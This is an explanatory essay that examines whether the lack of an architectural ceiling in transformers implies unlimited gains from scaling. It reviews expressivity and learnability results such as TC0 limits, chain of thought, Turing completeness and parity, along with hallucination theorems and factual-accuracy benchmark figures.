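# Does the absence of an architectural ceiling mean that scaling AI brings unlimited gains?

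## The argument from no ceiling to unlimited gains

Scaling means making AI models bigger by adding parameters, training data and computing power while keeping the method broadly the same. Many people in the field expect scaling to keep producing more capable models, and some of them point out that nothing in the architecture of today's models rules out any particular ability. They reason that a big enough model should therefore have any given ability, and that the gains should never end because developers can always build a bigger model. Some steps in this argument rest on proof and some on measurement, but the conclusion depends mostly on steps that are assumed.

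### The basic terms

The argument is about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a reply, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

Most of these models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a second operation then reworks each list separately. The model computes the probabilities from the final layer's output. Each model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before it produces a token. It can take more steps by writing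 out intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", and reading it back. "Architecture" means this general plan, not the size, data or training of any one model.

Parameters are the numbers that govern the arithmetic inside a model's layers. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), describes them as numerical knobs that set the strength of the connections between a model's units, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Two models with the same architecture but different parameters can behave quite differently. For example, one may translate French while the other outputs noise. An architectural ceiling, if one exists, is a level of ability that no model with that architecture could exceed, whatever its size or parameters.

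Pretraining is the stage that first gives the parameters useful values. A training program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that come next, and adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more probable. The pretraining loss is the average error that remains on unseen text. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. The main one is reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks and makes the better ones more likely. The researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model r1. It took an existing model, gave it hard problems, and trained it to do more of what it had done when it got the answer right and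 less of what it had done when it got the answer wrong.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, puts the training compute of the most advanced models at about 10^14 FLOP in 2010 and more than 10^26 now, according to OKDiario's *La reflexión de Mustafa Suleyman, jefe de la IA de Microsoft*. That is a trillionfold increase. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's error to its compute, size or data. These laws are the main quantitative evidence that scaling works.

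### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument needs three premises.

1. No ceiling: for each task, some transformer could do it. That is, there is a size and a setting of the parameters that would produce the right outputs.
2. Scaling works: as compute grows, the training procedure reaches such a model.
3. Compute can keep growing.
4. Therefore gains are unbounded: no level of ability stays out of reach forever.

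Some of the support for premise 1 is mathematical. *PENCIL* (2025), for example, proves that a transformer that writes out its working and erases the parts it has finished with can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The rest is that nobody has found a limit. Carlini points out that the laws of physics rule out reaching the moon with taller towers or hot-air balloons, but "No such physical law exists for LLMs". As far as anyone knows, he is right. Still, not knowing of a limit is weaker than knowing there is none. Carlini concedes this when he says that someone who claims to be able to build a box that outdoes humans at everything cannot defend the claim by saying that nobody has proved it impossible.

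Premise 1, that for each task some transformer could do it, also does not imply that one transformer could do every task. The premise would be true even if every task needed a separate model, and a collection of such models would be nothing like general intelligence.

The big gap is between premises 1 and 2. The set of all programs in Python, a common programming language, has no ceiling in the sense of premise 1, because whatever a computer can do, some Python program does. It doesn't follow that a programmer who writes longer and longer programs will eventually solve every problem, because the programmer still has to find the right program. Similarly, a proof that suitable parameter values exist doesn't show whether training, which adjusts the parameters gradually using a finite body of text, will ever find them, or how much computation that would take.

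The strong form of premise 2 that the conclusion requires already implies premise 1. If for every task there is some amount of compute at which training yields a model that can do it, then such a model exists. The absence of a ceiling therefore only removes one objection to unlimited gains, and any positive reason to expect them has to come from premise 2.

The evidence for premise 2 is an impressive record of improvement over the range of compute that developers have tried, but part of that improvement came from a change of method. Carlini recalls people saying in 2024 that models had levelled off at about the standard of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the year before. Then the new reinforcement-learning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's r1, did much better. The historical curve is therefore encouraging about whether AI will improve, but it overstates how much a given method gains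 from more compute.

Premise 3 is about the world outside the model, so it could fail for reasons unrelated to what a transformer can represent. Carlini notes that developers might run out of training data or compute, or investors might stop paying.

### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that AI has "no wall" may mean any of four things.

People who say that scaling AI has no ceiling may mean that there is no architectural ceiling, which is a claim about which models could exist and doesn't include a timeline. They may mean that scaling has brought gains so far, which is a claim about the past. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. People may also mean that gains will continue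 for some years, which is a forecast, or that gains will continue without bound, so that scaling eventually passes any level anyone names.

The last claim implies that there is no ceiling, but the claims are otherwise independent. Gains can continue for five more years and then stop. Growth without bound is even compatible with a decade without gains, since "eventually" doesn't specify when.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted further gains from scaling without claiming they would be unlimited. In ITPro's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt rejects claims AI scaling has peaked*, he saw no evidence that the scaling laws had begun to fail and expected two or three more rounds of large improvement within five years, but added, "They will eventually stop, but we're not there yet". Amodei's essay also makes a short-term forecast that does not depend on gains continuing forever. He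 writes that scaling laws have over a decade of evidence behind them, and that if they hold for "only a year or two longer" the likely result is AI that amounts to a country of geniuses in a data center. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years but doubts that this will make them dramatically different in nature.

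Other statements move from one claim to a stronger one. In November 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted "there is no wall". O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, takes him to mean that AI will advance to superhuman ability and beyond, and points to new chips and better algorithms as the context. Those are reasons to expect progress for a while, but they have little to do with whether a wall exists. Altman was more explicit a few months later in *Three Observations* (2025), where he wrote that it appears "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". He based this on the scaling laws being accurate over many orders of magnitude. That is the range researchers have measured, and "arbitrary" goes beyond it. He did qualify the claim with "it appears", and he made his larger conclusions depend on the trends continuing. Amodei made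 a similar jump in conversation with the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling* quotes him as saying "There's no end to the rainbow" and then "We don't see anything slowing down". The second remark is an observation and cannot support the first if the first is read literally, though it was a figure of speech and probably shouldn't be read that way.

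### Three curves that start alike

Past results cannot settle whether scaling brings unlimited gains, as an example shows. Let C be compute relative to today, so C = 10 means ten times as much, and suppose that a model's score on some test follows one of three formulas. All three start at 50 and rise forever.

| C | Bounded: 100 − 50/C^0.15 | Logarithmic: 50 + 10·log10(C) | Power: 50·C^0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
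| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 53 | 55 |
| 10 | 65 | 60 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 80 | 141 |
| 100,000 | 91 | 100 | 281 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 98 | 140 | 1,119 |

The bounded curve never reaches 100, because the shortfall of 50/C^0.15 shrinks but never reaches zero. The logarithmic curve gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. It eventually passes every level, but slowly. A score of 200 takes 10^15 times today's compute, which is a thousand times the growth since 2010 on Suleyman's figures. The power curve multiplies the score by about 1.4 with every tenfold increase and reaches 200 at roughly 10,000 times today's compute.

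After one doubling of compute, the bounded curve and the power curve are less than a point apart. On a test whose scores vary by two or three points between runs, nobody could tell which curve was the true one, even though the power curve has no ceiling. The bounded curve also stays ahead of the logarithmic curve until C is a little over 3,000, so an observer who judged by early results would think the curve with a ceiling was the more promising of the two. Suleyman also says that the leading laboratories multiply their computing capacity by about four each year. If the compute behind a single model grew at that pace, C would reach 10 in about 20 months and 100,000 in a little over eight years.

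Altman's description of the trend matches the logarithmic curve. He writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into it. Amodei writes that the scaling laws predict an exponential increase in cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power. Taken at face value, these are very different curves, although Altman and Amodei, who run rival companies, are looking at much the same history. They may differ partly because they have different units in mind. Altman adds that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so economic value would rise quickly even if intelligence rose slowly.

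Whether gains are bounded can depend on the units used to measure them. Suppose the score on the bounded curve is the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. The model fails one task in 2 at C = 1 and about one in 11 at C = 100,000. The number of tasks per failure therefore rises from 2 to about 11, and it keeps rising without limit even though the percentage can never exceed 100. Multiplied by 25, this number gives exactly the power curve in the last column. So "unlimited gains" has no definite meaning until someone says what is supposed to grow. But changing the units does not remove every ceiling. If a tenth of the tasks were permanently beyond the model, it would never average more than ten tasks per failure, no matter how much compute its developers added.

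### The opposite mistake

An architectural ceiling matters to a forecast only if it is close. Critics of scaling sometimes point to a limit of the architecture and conclude that progress is about to end, which is no better than inferring unlimited gains from the lack of a limit. The bounded curve has a ceiling by construction, but it still rises 15 points with the next tenfold increase in compute and another 10 with the one after that.

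A theorem may also apply only under conditions that working systems do not meet. For example, one supposed limit that Carlini examines is that a transformer's finite depth should stop it from reasoning more than a fixed number of steps ahead. This does limit a model that must answer at once, but it is much less of an obstacle for one that can write a chain of thought first. Around 2021, Carlini himself was fairly sure that training on next-token prediction could not produce text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now admits he was plainly wrong, though he still suspects that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential growth and says he has no idea what.

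Finally, a limit on transformers would not limit AI as a whole, because developers can change the design. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of scaling, quotes Sam Altman in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026) as betting that there is another architecture to find, one that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing sequences. Marcus reads the bet as a retreat, but it is consistent with "there is no wall", because a person can believe that transformers will keep improving and that something else would improve faster. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, holds that scaling LLMs will never produce human-level AI, and *Transformer* reports that he has responded by launching a company, AMI Labs, to build a different kind of system.

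## What a transformer can compute in principle

Premise 1, that for any given task some transformer could do it, has more mathematical support than the rest of the argument. The mathematics is about expressivity, meaning which computations a model could carry out under some setting of its parameters, whether or not training would find it. Many of the theorems support premise 1, but only under conditions that working models do not meet.

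### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as anyone likes, if the layer has enough units. Mathematicians later proved similar theorems for transformers. People often cite these universal approximation theorems when they say that a neural network can do anything.

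"Enough units" can mean a great many. For example, there are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, so a rule that gives each one an arbitrary yes-or-no answer takes about 10^30 bits to write down. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds about 10^13 bits. For most of these rules, the network the theorem guarantees is too big to build. The tasks people care about have patterns that allow much shorter descriptions, but the theorem doesn't specify how much shorter.

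The theorem also gives no practical way to find the right weights. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, but researchers don't expect to build a chatbot by adding terms to a polynomial. Transformers share universal approximation with methods that work far less well, so it can't be the reason transformers work.

### Answering in one pass

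Universal approximation lets the network grow with the task. Other research keeps the model fixed and examines what it can compute as its input gets longer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this work, which compares transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each compute one bit, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when their depth is fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

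A transformer that answers without a chain of thought falls within TC0 because it has a fixed number of layers. Attention computes weighted averages over the tokens, and a few levels of majority gates can compute such an average for any number of tokens. Replacing every layer with its circuit therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth. A longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so the model gets no extra sequential steps.

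Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It is in TC0, because majority gates can count, but not in AC0, which doesn't allow majority gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer falls into AC0 if its numbers have a fixed number of bits, so such a model must fail at parity on long enough strings. A transformer can avoid this only if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

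Two other tasks seem to be beyond TC0 altogether. Boolean formula evaluation means working out the value of a nested expression such as (1 AND (0 OR 1)) AND (NOT 0). Tracking a permutation of five objects is like watching five cups on a table and saying, after a long list of swaps, which cup is where. Both tasks are complete for NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. "Complete" means that if TC0 circuits could do either task, they could do everything in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that they can't, but nobody has proved it. In fact, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. (The number five matters here. With four cups or fewer, the task is within TC0.)

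Even if the conjecture is true, the limit applies to a fixed model given ever longer inputs, and scaling makes the model larger. A network can combine the swaps in neighbouring pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds cover a million swaps, and each further round doubles the number. If a round takes a fixed number of layers, a moderately deeper transformer can track the cups through a far longer list.

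### Chain of thought as a computer's memory

A chain of thought is another way around this limit, because each token adds a sequential step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine this way. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rules use the machine's current state and the symbol under the head to determine what to write, which way to move and which state to enter.

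The transformer in the proof uses each token to record what changed in one step, instead of writing out the whole tape. The token contains the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To produce the next token, the transformer does the following.

1. It adds up the recorded moves to find which cell the head is on. Attention produces averages, not sums, so the position comes out divided by the number of tokens so far. Merrill and Sabharwal get around this with a "layer-norm hash", which turns such fractions into vectors that match exactly when the underlying positions match.
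2. It attends to the most recent token from a time when the head was on the same cell.
3. It takes the symbol recorded there. If the head has never been on that cell, it takes the original input symbol or a blank.
4. It looks up the state and the symbol in the rule table, which its parameters encode, and writes the result as the next token.

For example, suppose that a machine has to add one twice to the binary number 01, starting at the right-hand digit.

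| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Token written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | 1 (from the input) | write 0, move left, continue first addition |
| 2 | left | 0 (from the input) | write 1, move right, begin second addition |
| 3 | right | 0 (from step 1) | write 1, halt |

At step 3 the input still shows a 1 in the right-hand cell. The transformer adds one move left and one move right, finds that the head is back where it started, and retrieves the 0 from step 1. The final number is 11, binary for three.

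Merrill and Sabharwal also showed how the power of such a model depends on the length of its chain of thought. If the input has n tokens, a chain of about log n tokens adds little. A chain of about n tokens is enough for the five cups, because the model can write down the new arrangement after each swap. With a chain whose length is polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. An ordinary computer can reproduce a chain of t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, so a problem that takes a computer an exponential number of steps also needs an exponentially long chain.

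Premise 1 alone would allow every task to need a separate model. The construction closes this gap because some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other machine from a written description of it. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to construct a single transformer of constant size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. But somebody has to write the program into the prompt, so the problem of finding the right parameters becomes one of finding the right prompt.

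### The conditions on the proofs

A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. For a transformer to be Turing complete through its chain of thought, that chain must have no length limit, and each new token must be able to attend to all the text so far. The transformer's numerical precision must also grow with the length of the text, since numbering the positions alone takes 20 bits for a million tokens and 40 bits for a trillion. This growth is slow, but a long enough text will need more bits than any fixed number format has.

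Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealised form of attention that gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax attention, the kind real models use, with an added encoding of the relative positions of tokens. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the precision constant and lets the context window, the amount of text the model can attend to at once, grow with the memory the task needs. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses low precision and lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

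In each of these proofs, something about the model grows. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that the proofs therefore describe a family of ever larger transformers, while a company deploys one model with a fixed context window and fixed precision. They find that what such a model can compute depends on how the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits in the window.

| What the software does when text overflows the window | What the whole system can compute |
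| --- | --- |
| Replaces older text with a summary | Only what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
| Adds new tokens to the end of a queue and slides the window along it | Whatever a machine can with memory proportional to the input |
| Lets the model read and write external memory | Anything computable |

A system that uses summaries cannot even check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. With a queue, a transformer can reach the computational power in the middle row while reading only two tokens at a time.

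The result for summaries is less limiting than it sounds. A million-token window with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can hold 10^5,000,000 different texts, and a machine with that many states can do a great deal. A laptop also has a fixed amount of memory, so by the same standard it isn't Turing complete either. Cui and colleagues are right about what the theorems prove, but that doesn't mean deployed models are close to the limit.

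*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) makes a stronger case against a lone transformer. It proves that a fixed transformer with finite precision can't do some computations even with unlimited context. One example is the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1, where each additional "+ 1" changes the right answer. In a finite-precision model, the codes that mark the tokens' positions eventually repeat, and the attention on individual tokens becomes so small that it rounds to zero. Past some length, the model can't tell one sum from a longer one, so it can't get them all right.

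Infinite precision only partly solves the problem. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token in an input of length n has an effect of at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so the model can't keep a fixed margin of confidence in answers that depend on single tokens. But for L = 100, ignoring the constant, the bound doesn't fall below 1 for good until n reaches about 10^278, so it places no useful limit on a deep model at any length that could physically exist. They also prove that, under further conditions, a randomized training procedure has zero probability of producing a model that is right on every input of every length. A model could fail that standard and still be right nearly always. It is an open question whether an infinite-precision transformer is Turing complete without such conditions.

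Qiao and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine, there is a transformer-based agent that gives the same outputs. An agent here is a loop with an external memory. In each pass, one transformer decides what to do next or whether to stop, another carries out the step, and simple tools write the result to memory. (A single transformer can do both.) Each pass reproduces one step of the Turing machine, so each call to the transformers is short and finite precision is enough.

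They also tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than the single model by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, it sometimes did no better, or did worse, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. This is useful evidence for working in steps, but expressions with 30 operators are far shorter than those the theorem is about. The single models probably failed because they made slips, not because they ran out of precision.

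Whether there is a ceiling depends on what counts as the system. A single finite transformer working alone has a ceiling, because there are tasks it will fail at if the input is long enough. The architecture has no ceiling in the sense that matters for scaling, because for any computable task and any limit on input length, some large enough transformer can do the task. An agent with unlimited memory has no such ceiling either, even if the model inside it is fixed.

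I would not read much optimism into the agent result, though.

Cui and colleagues point out that if the surrounding software can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing complete whatever the transformer does. Turing completeness therefore doesn't measure how capable a system is, because even a system with a useless model can have it.

### The hallucination theorems

Other theorems seem to show that there is a ceiling. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that five limitations bound the gains from scaling: hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), compression of long contexts, weak reasoning, fragile retrieval and poor alignment between text and images. Their boldest claim is that hallucination is mathematically inevitable.

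The core of the proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. If a computer program can list all the models in some class and all possible inputs, we can define the "true" answer to input 0 as something other than what model 0 outputs, the true answer to input 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input.

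Mohsin and colleagues go on to claim that every model is wrong infinitely often, but because of a slip, their printed proof contradicts each model only once. At input k it contradicts model number k mod (k+1), which is always k. The theorem still holds if the proof keeps returning to every model, for example in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2.

The theorem has limited meaning because the "truth" in its proof is a function built to disagree with the models, and nothing connects that function to any question a person might ask. The function is also computable, as Mohsin and colleagues note, so some program that isn't on the list of models gets every answer right.

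Mohsin and colleagues' second argument uses a real problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. A model that tries to do so must be wrong in infinitely many cases, because if it were wrong in only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would make it a perfect decider. This proof is sound, but it assumes that the model always answers yes or no. A more cautious program could run the given program for an hour, answer "it halts" if it stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but never state a falsehood. Mohsin and colleagues count a refusal as incompleteness, which is fair, but incompleteness is a different fault from hallucination.

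Limits of computability apply to every computer. Mohsin and colleagues stress that their results do not depend on the architecture or the training procedure, so the results give no reason to think that transformers are worse than any other design. They don't predict a plateau either, because they applied just as much to the weak models of 2019 as to today's. A model can also make infinitely many errors and still be wrong only rarely. For example, a model that was wrong only on inputs number 1, 10, 100 and so on would make ten mistakes in the first billion inputs.

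Their argument about arbitrary facts is more relevant to scaling. A fact that follows no pattern, such as an obscure person's date of birth, must be stored in the model, and Mohsin and colleagues calculate that the number of training examples needed grows slightly faster than the number of such facts. No finite model can store them all, but a bigger model can store more, so scaling raises this limit. A model that lacks a fact can also look it up or decline to answer.

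Measured rates of guessing support this reading, because they vary widely between models to which the same theorems apply. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes what the firm calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it answers wrongly, partially or not at all. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. The firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

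A model can have high accuracy and still give many wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's page, at 68%, but a net score of only 46. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Fable gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it failed to get right. An earlier version of the page listed the lowest such rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it answers few correctly.

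The most likely explanation for the spread is how developers train their models. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests that reward right answers but don't penalize wrong ones encourage models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. These habits can change quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a fall from 88% to 11% or less in about a year is far too large for that change alone to explain.

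## What training can find

Premise 2, that training reaches a capable model as compute grows, is about learnability, meaning which computations a training procedure can find with finite data and compute. The usual procedure is gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the average error on the training examples. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats both steps many times. Training can therefore miss a good setting of the parameters if no path of small improvements leads to it. This can easily happen with parity, the earlier task of checking for an odd number of 1s.

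### Parity by hand and by training

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer that computes parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. They chose all the parameters by hand.

1. The first layer averages over the whole text of n tokens, which gives the fraction k/n.
2. Each position i compares i/n with k/n. They match only at position k.
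3. The second layer tests whether the matching position is odd or even.

The string 1101 has three 1s, so k is 3. Position 3 therefore matches, and 3 is odd. The network got every test string right, at lengths up to 1,000. Chiang and Cholak then trained networks with the same number of layers from random starting parameters, but none learned parity under any of the training settings they tried.

The hand-built solution is hard to find partly because it needs precise parameters. If the parameter that computes k/n is 0.2% too large, the network counts 501 ones in a string that has 500, and its answer flips. As this parameter moves away from its correct value, the error rises and falls so rapidly that the downhill direction is a poor guide to the solution.

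The design is not the obstacle. Chiang and Cholak's network relied on a position code that depends on the total length of the string, which a model reading from left to right doesn't know in advance. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer network that computes parity without this and other impractical assumptions. It also proves that one layer is too few, but large language models have dozens.

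*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives a more general explanation. The average sensitivity of a task is the average number of bits in an input that would each change the right answer if flipped alone. For an input of n bits, parity has sensitivity n, because every bit matters. Deciding whether most bits are 1s has sensitivity around √n, and reading off the first bit has sensitivity 1. Hahn and Rofin proved that when sensitivity grows in proportion to n, a transformer that does the task sits in a very narrow minimum of the loss, where even a tiny random change to its parameters alters many of its answers on long enough inputs.

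They also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The transformers could learn parity at these lengths, but the loss around the solution rose more steeply as the strings got longer. For three less sensitive tasks, the rise was much gentler and hardly changed with length. The theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path training takes, so it doesn't establish a length at which training must fail.

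### Why intermediate steps help

Parity is even harder to learn when only some of the bits count and the learner doesn't know which. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, and any two different choices give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that is wrong about even one bit therefore does no better than a coin toss, and the average error gives almost no indication of how to improve it.

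*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a formal version of this. If the learner sees only inputs and final answers, and its gradients contain tiny errors of the worst possible kind, the number of updates it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits. The theorem covers any model trained this way, whether or not it is a transformer, so using a moderately larger model doesn't help. The limit is specific to this way of learning, since Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the right bits from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the string.

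The task becomes easy when the training data includes intermediate answers. Kim and Suzuki split the calculation into a tree that combines two bits at a time, and gave the model the correct result at every branch. Each result depends on just two earlier values, so there are at most a few thousand pairs to consider instead of 10^18 subsets. They proved that a one-layer transformer could then learn the task in a single update. The model was highly simplified. It had a built-in function for computing the parity of two bits, so training only had to find which bits to combine. The intermediate results also revealed much of the answer, since each one helps show which bits matter.

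Intermediate steps also remove the brittleness that Hahn and Rofin describe. If a model writes down the running parity after each bit, each new parity value depends only on the previous value and the next bit. In their experiments, the solution remained easy to find even at around 300 bits, and the loss around it became only slightly steeper.

### Problems longer than the training examples

Length generalization means that a model trained on problems up to some length also solves longer ones. It matters because training data is finite, while the theorems about Turing machines cover computations of any length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can learn a chain of thought from short examples and then continue it correctly on long ones.

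Their theory replaces gradient descent with an idealized learner that receives every correct chain of thought up to length n, counting the problem itself. The learner then chooses a simple transformer from a restricted class that fits all those chains perfectly. A task is length-generalizable if, once n is large enough, the chosen model also continues every chain correctly up to some longer test length.

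To find out which tasks qualify, Kraus and colleagues used C-RASP, a small programming language that mimics what attention does well. A C-RASP program can count earlier tokens of a given kind, add and compare the counts, and look a fixed number of tokens back. In earlier experiments, transformers tended to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program and to fail on tasks that don't.

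Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can write the chain of thought for a yes-or-no task, the task is in TC0, however long the chain is. TC0 already contains everything a transformer can do without a chain of thought. The program uses the input only through a fixed number of counts and the last few tokens, so inputs that share these must get the same chain and the same answer. For example, ten counts on an input of 1,000 bits can take about 10^30 combinations of values, while there are about 10^301 possible inputs. A circuit of fixed depth can compute the counts and look up the answer in a table that grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

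So with a fixed vocabulary, the idealized learner can't always generalize to longer problems for a task outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine still exists, but the learner doesn't reliably find it from short examples.

This result guarantees failure only at some test length, which could be far beyond the training length. A model that learned from chains of 1,000 tokens and succeeded on chains of up to a million would be consistent with it. Tracking five cups and evaluating Boolean formulas are also only conjectured to lie outside TC0.

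### Signposts and value changes

To simulate a Turing machine, a model has to return to a particular place in a long, repetitive text and pick out the latest of several similar records. Both operations generalize badly, but Kraus and colleagues found a workaround for each.

Signposts are unique tokens that label the positions in the input and the cells of the tape. They let the model find cell 7, for example, by looking for its label instead of working out how far back to look. During training, the labels start from a random number, so the model encounters high labels even when all its examples are short.

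Value-change encoding removes the need to find the latest record. Instead of noting that a cell now contains 0, the model notes that it changed from 1 to 0. Each record adds one to the count for the new symbol and subtracts one from the count for the old symbol. The current symbol is the one whose count is 1. In the earlier example of adding one twice to the binary number 01, the right-hand cell goes through these stages:

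| Record for the right-hand cell | Count for 0 | Count for 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Changes from 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The order of the records doesn't affect the totals, so counting is enough.

Kraus and colleagues proved that, with both devices and an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any test length. Simulating a one-tape machine takes about four chain-of-thought tokens per step. A real model can't have unlimited signposts, but its context window is fixed, so half as many signposts as the window has tokens would be enough. For a million-token window, that is 500,000 signposts, more than most models' entire vocabulary.

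### The experiments on format

Kraus and colleagues also tested the two devices with ordinary gradient descent. They used small models with 25 million parameters, based on OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design. They trained the models on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on problems of length up to 60.

For parity, a model using the plain format writes the running result after every bit, so the string 01101 gives "even, odd, even, even, odd". In the value-change format, it starts with "even" and writes a new result only when the result changes, which gives "even, odd, even, odd". The plain format requires the model to keep finding its place in the input, while the value-change format only requires it to alternate until it has written one more result than there are 1s. Models that used the value-change format worked reliably up to twice the training length, and those that used the plain format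 failed. Parity is in TC0, so the theorem doesn't rule out success with either format, and the difference came from how the model wrote down its work.

Signposts helped markedly on Boolean formulas. On permutations of five objects, models with signposts generalized to 1.7 times the training length, or about 51 swaps, and adding value changes helped further. When the training problems had up to 50 swaps, only one run with both signposts and value changes generalized, and Kraus and colleagues suspect that they hadn't trained these models for long enough. For each format, they tried seven random starting points under each of three training configurations and reported the best three runs, chosen partly by performance on longer problems. The results show that training can find a general solution, but not how often it does.

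The same ideas helped existing chat models without further training. Kraus and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B with five worked examples and used ordinary numbers as signposts. The models generally did better on both formulas and permutations, especially on longer problems. Some of the gain on formulas may have come from the prompt writer having already done the parsing, since the labels also showed which parts each operator applied to and in what order to evaluate them.

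### The cost of deeper reasoning

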